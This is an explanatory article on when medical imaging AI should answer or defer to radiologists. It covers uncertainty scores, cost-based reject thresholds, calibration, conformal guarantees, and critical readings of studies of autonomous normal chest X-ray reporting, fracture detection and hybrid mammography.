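The Mahalanobis distance was much better than the softmax probability at finding rulers and annotations. It was worse at finding mistakes, though only slightly for the skin photographs. Rejecting the images with the largest distances sometimes left a set on which the model was less accurate than on the full set.

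Anthony and Kamnitsas cite several researchers who would judge a detector by how well it picks out a model's wrong answers, whether or not the images are unfamiliar.

The hospital example shows why this is the better test. Suppose the model is wrong on 2% of familiar X-rays and 40% of out-of-distribution ones, which makes about 219 errors in 10,000 images. The 545 flagged images contain about 29 of these errors, while 545 images picked at random would contain about 12. If the model is instead wrong on 2% of both kinds, the flagged images contain about 11 errors, and the detector is no better than random selection at finding errors. The detector's area under the curve for finding out-of-distribution images is the same in both cases.

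Counting errors also has a weakness, because a model can be right for a bad reason. Anthony and Kamnitsas edited the rulers and annotations out of the images and found that some diagnoses had been correct only because of them. Filtering by softmax probability increased the share of such diagnoses among the unfamiliar images that remained. These diagnoses would count as correct in the test but could become errors at a clinic that uses rulers differently. The researchers recommend using both scores, first removing images with a large Mahalanobis distance and then those with low confidence. In their tests, this gave the most trustworthy answers but rejected more images than either score alone.

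Collecting enough errors to compare detectors is also hard. The hospital with 10,000 X-rays has only 50 out-of-distribution images and 20 errors among them, too few to compare two detectors reliably. Developers usually have to seek out unusual images, and the result depends on which ones they thought of. When Li and colleagues chose the features that best detected one collection of foreign photographs, their method became worse at detecting other collections.

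## Deciding which cases are too uncertain to answer

An image can pass every check described so far and still produce an uncertain prediction. Whether the software should answer depends on how likely it is to be wrong, and on how much harm a mistake would do compared with the time a radiologist would spend reviewing the case. Computer scientists use the term selective prediction for answering some cases and deferring the rest. It requires a score that ranks cases by certainty and a threshold that determines which ones the software defers.

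### The risk–coverage curve

Each threshold gives one pair of values for coverage and selective risk. Moving the threshold from strict to lenient traces a risk–coverage curve. To draw it, researchers sort the test cases from most to least certain and calculate *r_k*, the error rate among the *k* most certain cases, for every *k* from 1 to *n*. The average of these values is the area under the risk–coverage curve, or AURC:

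$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} r_k$$

Suppose two models each get four of five cases right, and we measure each model's error rate on its most certain case, then on its two most certain, and so on up to all five. The first model is least certain about its wrong answer, so its error rates are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1/5, and their average, the AURC, is 0.04. The second is most certain about its wrong answer, so its error rates are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5, and its AURC is 0.46. Both are 80% accurate, but only the first can lower its error rate by withholding its least certain answers.

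The choice of score can greatly affect the error rate. Geifman and El-Yaniv compared two scores on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs in 1,000 categories. One was the network's highest softmax probability. The other measured how much the answer varied when they ran the network repeatedly with random parts switched off. At 60% coverage, the error rate was 10% with the first score and more than 20% with the second.

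The curve depends only on how the scores rank the cases, so the scores do not have to be true probabilities. But like selective risk, it counts all errors equally, and it does not show which threshold a hospital should choose.

### Putting a price on a missed disease

The classic rule for choosing a threshold comes from Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). A system should answer if the expected loss from a mistake is lower than the loss from withholding the answer.

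For software that reports normal chest X-rays, withholding an answer means paying a radiologist, who may also make a mistake. Let *p* be the probability that an image shows disease, *h* the share of diseased images that the radiologist misses, *C*_read the cost of one reading and *C*_miss the cost of one missed disease. If the software reports the image as normal, the expected cost is *p C*_miss. If the radiologist reads it, the expected cost is *C*_read + *p h C*_miss. The automatic report is cheaper when

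$$p\,C_{\text{miss}} < C_{\text{read}} + p\,h\,C_{\text{miss}}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p\,(1-h)\,C_{\text{miss}} < C_{\text{read}}$$

Suppose that missing one diseased image is as bad as having a radiologist read 500 images. If the radiologist is perfect, the software should report an image as normal only when the probability of disease is below 1/500, or 0.2%. If the radiologist misses 27.7% of diseased images, as a sensitivity of 72.3% in Danish radiology reports would imply, the threshold rises to 0.2%/0.723, or about 0.28%. The assumed harm of a miss affects the threshold much more than the radiologist's errors do. If a miss is as bad as 2,000 readings, the threshold with a perfect radiologist falls to 0.05%.

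The rule leaves out the radiologist's false alarms. If radiologists wrongly flag 5% of healthy patients, and each false alarm costs as much as 20 readings, sending them a healthy patient's image costs about as much as two readings instead of one. The threshold for a reader who never misses disease then doubles to about 0.4%.

The rule also uses the same *h* for every image. Abnormal images with very low scores probably show faint disease, which radiologists miss more often than average. Some deferral rules therefore estimate the reader's error for each case.

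Many hospitals would hesitate to assign a number to the harm of a missed tumour. They could instead set a maximum error rate or a minimum share of cases that the AI must answer. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, proved that all three approaches lead to the same kind of rule, in which the AI answers when the expected loss for that case is below a threshold. The threshold still implies a weight for a miss. A hospital that accepts automatic normal reports up to a 1% probability of disease is acting as if one miss were as bad as needing 100 extra readings by a perfect radiologist.

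### When the stated probability is wrong

A threshold of 0.2% makes sense only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that about two in every 1,000 images with a score of 0.2% are abnormal. If one miss counts as much as 500 readings, reporting these 1,000 images automatically saves 1,000 readings and causes two misses, so the benefit and harm are equal. If ten of the images are abnormal, it still saves 1,000 readings, but the ten misses count as much as 5,000. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class.

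Researchers usually check calibration by dividing the cases into groups with similar stated probabilities. The expected calibration error is the average gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\lvert \text{observed}_b - \text{stated}_b \rvert$$

where *n_b* is the number of cases in group *b*. Sadib, Mukit and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification*, trained five networks to recognise cancer in ultrasound images of lumps in the thyroid gland. Their calibration error was 0.014 on held-out images from the collection used for training and 0.190 on a different collection. The first figure is good by usual standards, but 1.4 percentage points is still seven times the 0.2% threshold. A hospital that uses such a low threshold needs to check calibration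 among the lowest scores.

One reason calibration fails at a new hospital is that disease is more or less common there. If diseased and healthy patients' images look the same in both places, the correction is simple. With π for the share of patients who have the disease,

$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}} = \frac{p_{\text{old}}}{1-p_{\text{old}}} \times \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}/(1-\pi_{\text{new}})}{\pi_{\text{old}}/(1-\pi_{\text{old}})}$$

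If software moves from a clinic where 20% of chest X-rays are abnormal to an emergency department where 50% are, the odds of disease at every score are four times as high. An image to which the software assigns a 0.2% probability of disease now has a true probability of about 0.8%. *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model* reports such a difference for a model that predicts damage to the heart's arteries in children with Kawasaki disease. The damage affected 2.4% of patients in one city and 9.7% in another, and the researchers corrected the model by adding a constant to its score.

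Adding a constant cannot help if the new images also make disease harder to distinguish from health. *A Modular Diabetic Retinopathy Analysis Framework for Lesion Segmentation and Severity Grading* reports that an eye screening model recognised 92.7% of patients who needed referral in its own collection but only 35.0% in another. Adjusting the model with labelled images from the second collection recovered only part of the loss. By contrast, *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that chest X-ray models at new institutions usually kept their high sensitivity but lost specificity. Software that reports only normal images would then defer many healthy patients, which reduces coverage more than safety.

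Calibrating a model on one collection of images does not protect against overconfidence on another. In *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models*, Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026) trained two networks to find collapsed lungs and fluid around the lungs in X-rays from Stanford. They calibrated the networks with temperature scaling, which divides the score *z* by a constant *T* before converting it to a probability. The networks were underconfident on the Stanford validation images, so the best values of *T* were below 1, which makes every answer more confident. On X-rays from another collection, this barely changed the calibration error, and average confidence in wrong answers increased for both networks and both conditions, in one case from 72% to 76%.

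The four increases follow from the arithmetic, although Zhang and colleagues present them as a systematic effect. Dividing by a *T* below 1 raises the confidence of every answer without changing which ones are wrong. The more useful result is that the correction chosen at Stanford brought no consistent improvement elsewhere. The Stanford validation set had only 202 images, very few for choosing a correction.

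### Setting a threshold with a guaranteed error rate

Developers can avoid relying on stated probabilities by counting errors on held-out images with known answers. The observed error rate alone is too optimistic, because a threshold may look good by luck. Selective risk control uses an upper bound instead. If a threshold accepts *m* held-out images and *k* of the answers are wrong, the bound *b* is the solution of

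$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{m}{j} b^j (1-b)^{m-j} = \delta$$

The bound *b* is the true error rate at which the probability of seeing *k* errors or fewer would be only δ. *ShiftGuard* (2026) describes the procedure. The developer fixes a list of candidate thresholds before looking at any held-out answers, calculates the bound for each, and chooses the threshold that accepts the most images while keeping the bound within the target.

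In a hypothetical example, a developer wants an error rate of at most 1% and accepts a 5% risk that the guarantee is wrong. Testing three thresholds creates three opportunities for one to pass by chance, so the developer divides the 5% by three when calculating the bound on each threshold's error rate.

| Threshold | Images accepted | Errors | Observed error rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
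| Strict | 1,000 | 1 | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Medium | 2,000 | 8 | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| Lenient | 3,000 | 27 | 0.9% | 1.3% |

The lenient threshold has an observed error rate below 1%, but the bound on its error rate is too high, so the developer chooses the medium threshold. If no threshold passes, the system answers no cases. *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (2026) states this rule explicitly.

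Geifman and El-Yaniv tested a similar method on small photographs in ten categories. They required, with 99.9% certainty, an error rate of at most 1% on the cases the system answered. On new photographs from the same collection, the system answered 78.6% of cases and got 0.92% of those wrong.

Showing that an error rate is very low takes a lot of data. To show with 95% confidence that at most 0.2% of automatic normal reports miss disease, a developer who tests one threshold needs 1,497 accepted images without a miss. One miss raises the requirement to about 2,370. Testing 21 candidate thresholds requires 3,018 images without a miss, and testing 1,000 requires 4,947.

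Conformal prediction produces a set of possible answers that is guaranteed to contain the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. For each held-out image, the developer calculates 1 minus the probability the model assigned to the right answer. With 999 images and a 95% target, the 950th smallest result becomes the limit. For a new image, the set contains every answer for which 1 minus the model's probability is no greater than this limit. Software could report "normal" when that is the only answer in the set and defer the case when the set also contains "abnormal".

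The 95% applies to all cases, however, not just to those the software completes. Suppose 600 of 1,000 images get a single answer and 400 get both possible answers. A set with both answers always includes the right one, so all 50 permitted errors could fall among the 600, an error rate of 8.3%. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) controls the error rate among accepted cases by using two thresholds, one for accepting a case and one for the size of its set.

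The same idea works for measurements. *Radiation-Preserving Selective Imaging for Pediatric Hip Dysplasia* (2025) uses it to decide whether an ultrasound scan of a child's hip is enough or the child also needs an X-ray. The software subtracts a safety margin, based on its past errors, from its measurements of the hip. If it measures an angle of 66 degrees and the margin is five degrees, it bases the decision on 61 degrees.

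Some of these guarantees hold only on average over many possible sets of held-out images, while others hold with high probability for the set the developer has. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) compared both kinds on ImageNet and found the high-probability version the most conservative, so a system that uses it answers fewer cases. That version is more useful to a hospital that sets its threshold once, because it limits the chance that an unrepresentative held-out set leads to a threshold that allows too many errors.

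### Where the guarantee stops

All these methods assume that future cases come from the same source as the held-out ones. *From Augmentation to Synthetic Evidence* (2026) shows how badly a threshold can fail when they do not. Its detector is meant to identify computer-generated chest X-rays, and the researchers set the threshold to flag 5% of genuine images in one collection. In another collection, it flagged 568 of 957 genuine images (59.4%). A second version, which used features from a medical model, still flagged 15.9%.

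The guarantee can fail even if the images look the same. When *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) resampled its test images to change only the mix of diagnoses, the prediction sets contained the right answer less often than promised. If a hospital knows its mix from past records, developers can reweight the held-out images to match. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026), the sets from models that predict kidney disease contained the right answer for only 22–25% of patients in a new population, against a target of 90%. The paper suggests using such a drop as an alarm, but a hospital can detect it only if someone keeps confirming the right answer for a sample of patients.

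A guarantee can also hold for the whole stream while the error rate is much higher for one group of patients, as *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) warns. Suppose the software completes 900 X-rays from patients who can stand, with an error rate of 0.5%, and 100 taken at the bedside, with an error rate of 5.5%. The overall rate is 1%, which meets the target. If a flu outbreak raises the share of bedside X-rays to 30%, the overall rate doubles to 2%, even though the software and the error rate within each group stay the same. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) describes the same problem and proposes weighting the held-out data by group.

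AuntMinnie's *AI fracture detection device validated across three European hospitals* gives a real example of an overall figure hiding a difference between groups. The program RBfracture was tested on 500 patients at each hospital. Its overall sensitivity was 80–86%, but for wrists and hands it was 75% at one hospital and 91–94% at the other two. Separate thresholds for each group would help, but each group would then need its own held-out images, with at least 1,497 accepted for a 0.2% limit.

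### A chest X-ray system that checks its own doubts

*AT-CXR* applies selective prediction in a complete, though experimental, system for detecting pulmonary oedema, a build-up of fluid in the lungs. The system may answer directly if the image fits the reference collection and the model's confidence is at least 0.60. This threshold is low, since a calibrated model would be wrong four times in ten at exactly that confidence.

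Otherwise, the system runs the further checks described earlier, which use altered copies of the image or require at least three of four networks to agree. The last step is a general-purpose model that reads both text and images. The system passes this model's answer to a person as a suggestion and never issues it automatically. One version runs these steps in a fixed order, and in the other, a language model chooses the next step.

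The researchers used 1,000 X-rays, half of them with oedema, and compared both versions with four ordinary networks.

| | Four ordinary networks | Fixed order | Language model chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| AURC | 4.0–5.1% | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| Error rate at 80% coverage | 6.5–9.1% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Coverage at 5% error | 59–69% | 98.5% | 98.9% |
| Accuracy on all images | 86.2–87.8% | 93.8% | 95.3% |

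The last two rows partly repeat each other. The better version was wrong on only 4.7% of all images, so it hardly needed to withhold any answers to stay within a 5% limit. The accuracy figure also includes suggestions on cases the system left to people. The results don't include the number of those cases, so the coverage a hospital would get from the actual rules is unknown.

The error rate of 1.4% at 80% coverage is more informative, and it is a large improvement on the ordinary networks. It is also surprising, because each network the system uses is right only 86–88% of the time. The result needs confirmation on images from another hospital. Half of the test images showed oedema, far more than in most hospitals, and an X-ray without oedema is not necessarily normal. The difference between the two versions is well within the variation between test runs, so a developer who wanted easy validation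 could choose the fixed order with little apparent loss of performance.

### Fracture software that can answer "suspicion"

Several commercial fracture programs give one of three answers, which Morton, in *AI fracture detection tools tested head-to-head*, lists as "none", "suspicion" and "yes". The middle answer could serve as a deferral, with a doctor checking only those patients. That would be safe only if very few patients with fractures were marked "none".

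*Evaluation of commercial AI algorithms for the detection of fractures* (Luiken, Lemke and colleagues, 2025) compared three commercial programs on 2,926 X-rays of 22 body parts from 1,037 adults in Munich. The reference standard was the radiologist's report, or a CT scan where one was available. Fractures were present in 29.6% of patients, but only 13.7% had an acute one. The last column below is calculated from the published figures.

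| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Share of negative patients who had a fracture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rayvolve | 79.5% | 90.3% | 9% |
| BoneView | 75.6% | 92.3% | 10% |
| RBfracture | 60.9% | 93.6% | 15% |

Sensitivity and specificity require two categories, so calculating them means counting "suspicion" as either positive or negative. Counting it as positive raises sensitivity and lowers specificity. A report on a program with three possible answers needs to give the number of patients and the number of fractures for each answer.

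Many of the missed fractures were probably old and needed no treatment, but a negative group in which 9–15% of patients have a fracture is still far from safe for automatic reporting. Luiken and colleagues conclude that the programs should assist radiologists, not replace them. According to Morton, they also suggest that RBfracture's high specificity makes it valuable for ruling out fractures, which seems backwards. High specificity makes a positive result more trustworthy, but ruling out a fracture requires high sensitivity, and RBfracture had the lowest sensitivity of the three programs.

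The missed cases are also mostly subtle ones. In *Comparative accuracy of two commercial AI algorithms for musculoskeletal trauma detection* (2025), subtle abnormalities made up 66% of one program's misses and 70% of the other's, but 20% and 18% of their correct detections. A program's performance on obvious fractures is therefore little evidence of whether its "none" result is reliable for a patient with a hairline crack.

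### Mammograms that no radiologist reads

The strongest of these examples comes from breast cancer screening in the Netherlands, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes a study in which Sarah Verboom and colleagues at Radboud University Medical Center applied an AI model to 41,469 past examinations of 15,522 women. AuntMinnie's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* identifies the company behind the model as ScreenPoint Medical.

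For each examination, the model estimated the probability of cancer and the uncertainty of that estimate. The best measure of uncertainty was the entropy of the average score for the most suspicious region, which is low when that score is close to 0% or 100% and highest at 50%. When uncertainty was low, the AI alone decided whether to recall the woman for more tests; otherwise, two radiologists read the examination as usual. The researchers chose the thresholds using data from half of the women and tested them on the other half.

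| | Two radiologists read everything | Radiologists read only uncertain cases |
|---|---|---|
| Share of examinations that radiologists read | 100% | 61.9% |
| Women recalled per 1,000 examinations | 23.9 | 23.6 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 examinations | 6.7 | 6.6 |

The model performed better on the cases it was certain about, with an area under the curve of 0.96, compared with 0.87 on the rest. In the certain cases, it would have missed only one of the cancers that screening had originally found. The first radiologist had seen nothing abnormal in that case, but the second had considered the breast suspicious.

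This is good evidence that the uncertainty score separates easy cases from hard ones, but the study used old examinations, and radiologists who see only difficult mammograms may read them differently. Both halves of the data came from the same screening programme in Utrecht between 2003 and 2018, so the test does not show whether the thresholds would work with other equipment or in another population. Younger women with dense breasts were more likely to get an uncertain score, so the saving would be smaller in a programme that screens more of them.

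*AI guided hybrid reading maintains mammography accuracy* also reports that the AI would have made the decision alone for 19% of the women recalled. Verboom notes that most women want at least one radiologist to read their mammogram, and suggests that radiologists could also review the AI's recalls. This would add little work, because the AI recalls only about 4.5 women per 1,000 examinations. The share of examinations read by radiologists would rise from 61.9% to roughly 62.4%. Radiologists would still not read the mammograms of women the AI clears on its own, which account for nearly all of the reduction in radiologists' workload.

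### Missing knowledge and real ambiguity

A model can be uncertain because it was trained on too few similar cases (epistemic uncertainty) or because the image itself doesn't contain enough information to answer the question (aleatoric uncertainty). More training data can reduce the first kind but not the second.

Comparing the predictions of several separately trained networks can help to show whether uncertainty comes from an ambiguous image or from too little training data. If each network's prediction is uncertain but they all give similar probabilities, the image is probably ambiguous. If the disagreement score *D* described earlier is high, more training data would probably make the networks' predictions more similar.

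Sadib and colleagues made disagreement a separate check in their thyroid system. The system first sends images with high disagreement to a radiologist. In the main version, about 80% of images pass this check. For those images, the system recommends a needle biopsy if the probability of cancer is high, suggests no biopsy if it is low, and sends everything in between to a radiologist.

On images from the collection used for training, disagreement among the five networks predicted errors less well than the softmax score, with an AURC of 0.045 against 0.031 (lower is better). This is probably because many of the errors came from ambiguous images on which all five networks were similarly unsure. Disagreement was more useful as a warning on the second collection, where a stricter version of the check, set to let half of the images through, let through only 20.5%.

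The warning was not enough to keep the remaining answers reliable. The main version sent 63% of images to a radiologist, up from 31%, yet only 62% of its biopsy recommendations were for cancers, down from 95%. Cancer was less common in the second collection, at 38% of images instead of 71%, but that alone would have lowered the 95% only to about 83%. The rest of the fall means the networks often agreed on a wrong answer.

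The two kinds of uncertainty need different remedies. If the networks disagree about children with a rare bone disorder, the developer can collect more X-rays of such children, and a specialist can read their X-rays in the meantime. If experts also disagree, as the two radiologists did about the mammogram that the AI missed, more training images will not resolve the uncertainty. To identify these ambiguous images, researchers need several experts to label each one independently, because a single label does not show whether experts disagree.

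Deferral also helps less when an image is ambiguous. A radiologist who misses half of the cancers on a certain kind of image has an *h* of 0.5 in the cost rule, so passing such images to that radiologist prevents only half of the harm. For those patients, a second reader or a different test, such as an ultrasound scan, may help more than deferral to one radiologist.

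## Chest X-ray software that reports only normal images

ChestLink avoids many ambiguous images because it reports only X-rays that look clearly normal and doesn't need to identify a patient's disease. Its maker, the Lithuanian company Oxipit, now belongs to the medical imaging firm Sectra, according to AuntMinnie's *Sectra completes acquisition of AI firm Oxipit*.

### One automatic answer

RSNA's *AI Accurately Identifies Normal and Abnormal Chest X-rays* (2023) describes ChestLink's two outputs, "high-confidence normal" and "not high-confidence normal". The second is not a diagnosis, because it covers both diseased patients and healthy ones whose X-rays left some doubt. A radiologist reads all the X-rays in this group. Keski-Filppula, Nikki and colleagues (2022) add in *Using artificial intelligence to detect chest X-rays with no significant findings* that ChestLink issues a normal report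 only for adults who stood for the X-ray with the beam passing from back to front, so a person always reads the X-rays of children and of patients X-rayed in bed.

Some programs score many findings separately. The simplest way to turn those scores into a single decision is to use the highest one. If *s_i* is the score for finding *i* and *t* is the threshold, then

$$s(x) = \max_i s_i(x), \qquad \text{report as normal if } s(x) < t$$

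With a threshold of 0.05, an X-ray that scores 0.30 for a lung nodule goes to a radiologist even if all its other scores are close to zero.

Requiring an X-ray to pass every check makes it hard for a healthy person to get an automatic report. Suppose a program checks for 75 findings, as many as Oxipit lists for its assistive program ChestEye, and each check wrongly flags 1% of healthy X-rays. If the false alarms are independent, only 0.99⁷⁵, or 47%, of healthy X-rays pass all the checks. At 1.5% per check, only 32% pass. In practice, false alarms overlap, so these numbers are only a rough guide, but they show how software with good individual checks can still clear only a third of healthy patients.

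*Evaluating the Diagnostic Accuracy of an Artificial Intelligence Tool for Pulmonary Abnormalities* tested ChestEye at a less cautious setting in 1,470 mostly ambulatory patients. The software recognised only 29 of 116 enlarged hearts. It labelled 1,089 X-rays as having no heart or lung findings, but 93 of those (1 in 12) did have one. That error rate may be tolerable when a radiologist also looks at every image, but it would be far too high for automatic reports.

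### Why "normal" is hard to establish

Software that reports chest X-rays as normal must rule out every important abnormality, including ones its developers never listed, while software that looks for a collapsed lung only has to check for that one condition.

Software that checks for an incomplete list of abnormalities can wrongly clear an abnormal X-ray. In *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists’ workload*, Schalekamp, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) used Lunit INSIGHT CXR3, which scores ten abnormalities, to find normal X-rays, although Lunit had not designed it for that purpose. They treated an X-ray as normal if its highest score was low enough. One of the X-rays cleared this way showed a mass at the root of the lung, which a CT scan confirmed. The researchers suspect the program missed the mass because it checks for widening of the central chest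 only at the upper level.

Doctors also have no agreed definition of "normal", as Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) found in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*. A healed rib fracture or a slightly worn spine is an abnormality, but a radiologist may leave it out of the report on an 80-year-old with a cough. The expected changes after an operation may be normal for that patient, but software without information about the surgery may flag them as abnormal.

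An accurate normal report can also mislead. Nash and colleagues give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan even if the X-ray is normal. A radiologist who reads these details in the request can recommend the scan, but software that analyses only the image doesn't receive them.

### One wrong report in 13

The most informative independent test of ChestLink is *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Plesner, Müller and colleagues, 2023), which used X-rays from 1,529 consecutive adult patients at four hospitals around Copenhagen. Two chest radiologists set the reference standard without seeing the software's results, and a third settled disagreements. They counted even trivial findings as abnormal, which left only 429 normal X-rays.

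ChestLink recognised 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays, a sensitivity of 99.1%, and classified 120 of the 429 normal ones as normal, a specificity of 28.0%. It would therefore have issued 130 normal reports, of which ten (7.7%, or 1 in 13) were wrong by the reference standard. The sensitivity looks much better because it measures the ten errors against all 1,100 abnormal X-rays rather than the 130 normal reports. The published automation rate of 7.8% counts only the 120 correct reports, while coverage, at 8.5%, includes all 130.

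Nine of the ten errors were minor, such as an extra rib in the neck or slight wear in the spine. The tenth was critical, involving a 44-year-old man with chest pain and breathlessness whose X-ray had very faint signs of pneumonia. A CT scan five hours later showed the pneumonia clearly. The radiologist who wrote the original report had also called the X-ray normal. One critical error in 130 reports is too few to estimate the rate reliably, and the true rate could be as high as about 4%.

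Much of the publicity compared ChestLink with the hospitals' own radiology reports, which had a sensitivity of 72.3%. Diagnostic Imaging headlined its article *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports*. But 190 of the 299 abnormal X-rays that the hospitals had reported as normal showed only minor findings, which these hospitals do not routinely mention. The gap was much smaller for critical findings, for which the reports had a sensitivity of 93.5% and ChestLink 99.8%.

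The radiologists also recognised 91.8% of the normal X-rays. They could probably match ChestLink's sensitivity if they too flagged 72% of healthy patients, but their reports would then be useless. The researchers say that comparing the two accuracies is not meaningful. Two of them disclosed financial ties to the medical device industry, according to HealthDay's *AI Has High Sensitivity for Abnormal Chest Radiographs*.

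### One in 189, or one in 11

Keski-Filppula and colleagues tested ChestLink on X-rays from primary care in the Finnish city of Oulu. They started with 10,000 and analysed 9,579 after excluding children, pregnant women, poor-quality images and unsuitable views. The reference standard was the original radiologist's report, which a program from Oxipit classified as normal or abnormal.

ChestLink cleared 1,701 X-rays. After the researchers removed the text program's mistakes, 156 of these still had a report that described an abnormality. Two radiologists looked at the 156 images again and judged that 147 showed nothing significant. That left nine errors, or 1 in 189 automatic reports. The published sensitivity of 99.8% and specificity of 36.4% are based on this count. Four of the nine patients had a slightly enlarged heart, four had slightly denser areas in the lungs, and one had a little fluid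 around a lung.

The second reading greatly improved the result. Judged against the original reports, 1 in 11 automatic reports was wrong and sensitivity was 96.9%. Many of the 147 changes seem reasonable. A healed rib fracture, for example, needs no treatment. But the researchers also dismissed findings visible only in side views, because this version of ChestLink did not analyse those views. A patient with such a finding would still have received a wrong report.

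The two radiologists rechecked only the X-rays where the software and the original report disagreed, so they could remove errors from the count but hardly add any. They could not find abnormalities that both the software and the original radiologist had missed. Schalekamp and colleagues also criticise this procedure as biased. Both reviewing radiologists were authors of the study, and another author worked for Oxipit.

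The number of wrong reports for each right one depends on the share of abnormal X-rays, π, and on the software's accuracy:

$$\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{right}} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \frac{1-\text{sensitivity}}{\text{specificity}}$$

| | Denmark | Finland | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal X-rays for each normal one | 2.56 | 1.06 | 2.4 times |
| Abnormal X-rays missed | 0.91% | 0.18% | 5.0 times |
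| Normal X-rays cleared | 28.0% | 36.4% | 1.3 times |
| Wrong reports per 1,000 right ones | 83 | 5.3 | about 16 times |

The Finnish patients were healthier, which explains a factor of 2.4. The largest factor is the difference in missed abnormalities, and much of that difference comes from how "normal" was defined. If every finding counts, 1 in 13 automatic reports was wrong in Denmark and 1 in 11 in Finland. If only significant findings count, the error rates were 1 in 130 and 1 in 189. ChestLink may have performed about equally well in both countries.

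### Three British studies

The largest ChestLink comparison used 82,761 British X-rays. AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting* summarises the conference presentation by Sonam Vadera and colleagues. Clinicians had reported 37,048 of the X-rays as normal, and ChestLink cleared 9,821 of these. It also cleared 426 that clinicians had reported as abnormal, 15 of them with significant findings. The presentation gives an error rate of 4.3%, which is 426 divided by 9,821. Dividing by all 10,247 X-rays that ChestLink cleared gives 4.2%.

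A competing product, red dot from the British company Behold.ai, averages the scores from several networks into one abnormality score for each X-ray. *Real-World Performance of Autonomously Reporting Normal Chest Radiographs in NHS Trusts* (Smith, Naunton Morgan and colleagues, 2023) covers six weeks at two English hospital trusts that were already using it. The software cleared 930 of 4,654 X-rays, all requested by family doctors, and auditing radiologists found 36 of the cleared X-rays abnormal. The paper gives an error rate of 0.77%, which is 36 out of all 4,654. Among the cleared X-rays, the rate was 3.9%, or 1 in 26.

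Nine of the 36 errors involved poor images, for example ones that cut off the top of a lung or the corner beside the diaphragm. A better quality check could have stopped those errors. None of the 36 images had a significant finding, but the study's list of significant findings leaves out pneumonia, so the critical miss in Denmark might not have counted as significant.

All five authors worked for Behold.ai. One radiologist did 84% of the audits and knew that the software had classified the images as normal, which may have encouraged agreement. The researchers also adjusted the thresholds afterwards to make the software clear exactly 20% of X-rays, so the results do not describe the settings the hospitals used. Keski-Filppula and colleagues cite an earlier study of red dot in which four of 584 cleared X-rays had critical findings, including two lung masses.

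*AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* (Storey, Chung and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest recent evidence. It is a prospective study of a third product, Annalise CXR Enterprise, at five British hospital sites over a year. The trial was silent, meaning that the software analysed new patients' X-rays but had no influence on their care. Annalise cleared 12,422 of 63,083 X-rays as normal. Text-reading software classified the reports for about 750 of these as abnormal, but 412 of those classifications were errors, leaving roughly 340 misses. Experts judged 31 of the misses clinically significant, mostly subtle or overlapping lesions. The published rate of clinically significant misses, 0.05%, is again a share of all X-rays. Among cleared X-rays, the rate was 0.25%, or 1 in 401.

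| Study | X-rays cleared | Abnormal by the stricter count | Serious findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plesner and colleagues, Denmark | 130 (8.5%) | 10 (1 in 13) | 1 (1 in 130) |
| Schalekamp and colleagues, Netherlands | 314 (18.8%) | 60 (1 in 5) | 4 (1 in 79) |
| Keski-Filppula and colleagues, Finland | 1,701 (17.8%) | 156 (1 in 11) | 9 (1 in 189) |
| Smith and colleagues, England | 930 (20.0%) | 36 (1 in 26) | 0 |
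| Vadera and colleagues, UK | 10,247 (12.4%) | 426 (1 in 24) | 15 (1 in 683) |
| Storey and colleagues, UK | 12,422 (19.7%) | about 340 (1 in 37) | 31 (1 in 401) |

The table is a poor basis for ranking the products because each study defined "serious" differently. The Danish and Dutch researchers had specialists label every X-ray and found the highest shares of serious errors. The two largest studies relied on routine reports, which don't include abnormalities that both the software and the reporting radiologist missed.

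### Healthier patients and better-looking numbers

Automatic normal reports are more often right when fewer X-rays are abnormal. If software has a sensitivity of 99% and a specificity of 30%, 7% of its normal reports are wrong when 70% of X-rays are abnormal, but 0.4% are wrong when 10% are. In *Accuracy of an artificial intelligence-enabled diagnostic assistance device*, where 12% of X-rays were abnormal, the software reported 348 as normal, and two of those reports were wrong.

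Screening programmes for healthy people are therefore an attractive market. A clinic in Kaunas, Lithuania, uses ChestLink for check-ups of employees and drivers, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Oxipit secures Lithuanian ChestLink contract*. Oxipit says the software reports up to 80% of routine healthy X-rays at another Lithuanian clinic, which is more than twice the share in the Danish and Finnish studies.

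When few X-rays are abnormal, though, software can miss many of them and still have a low share of wrong normal reports. Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, reviewed 11 studies, including one of about a million X-rays from India. Only 0.3% of those X-rays were abnormal. The software missed a third of the abnormal ones (1,011 of 3,033), yet about 1 in 1,000 of its normal reports was wrong. A program that called every X-ray normal would have been wrong about three times in 1,000.

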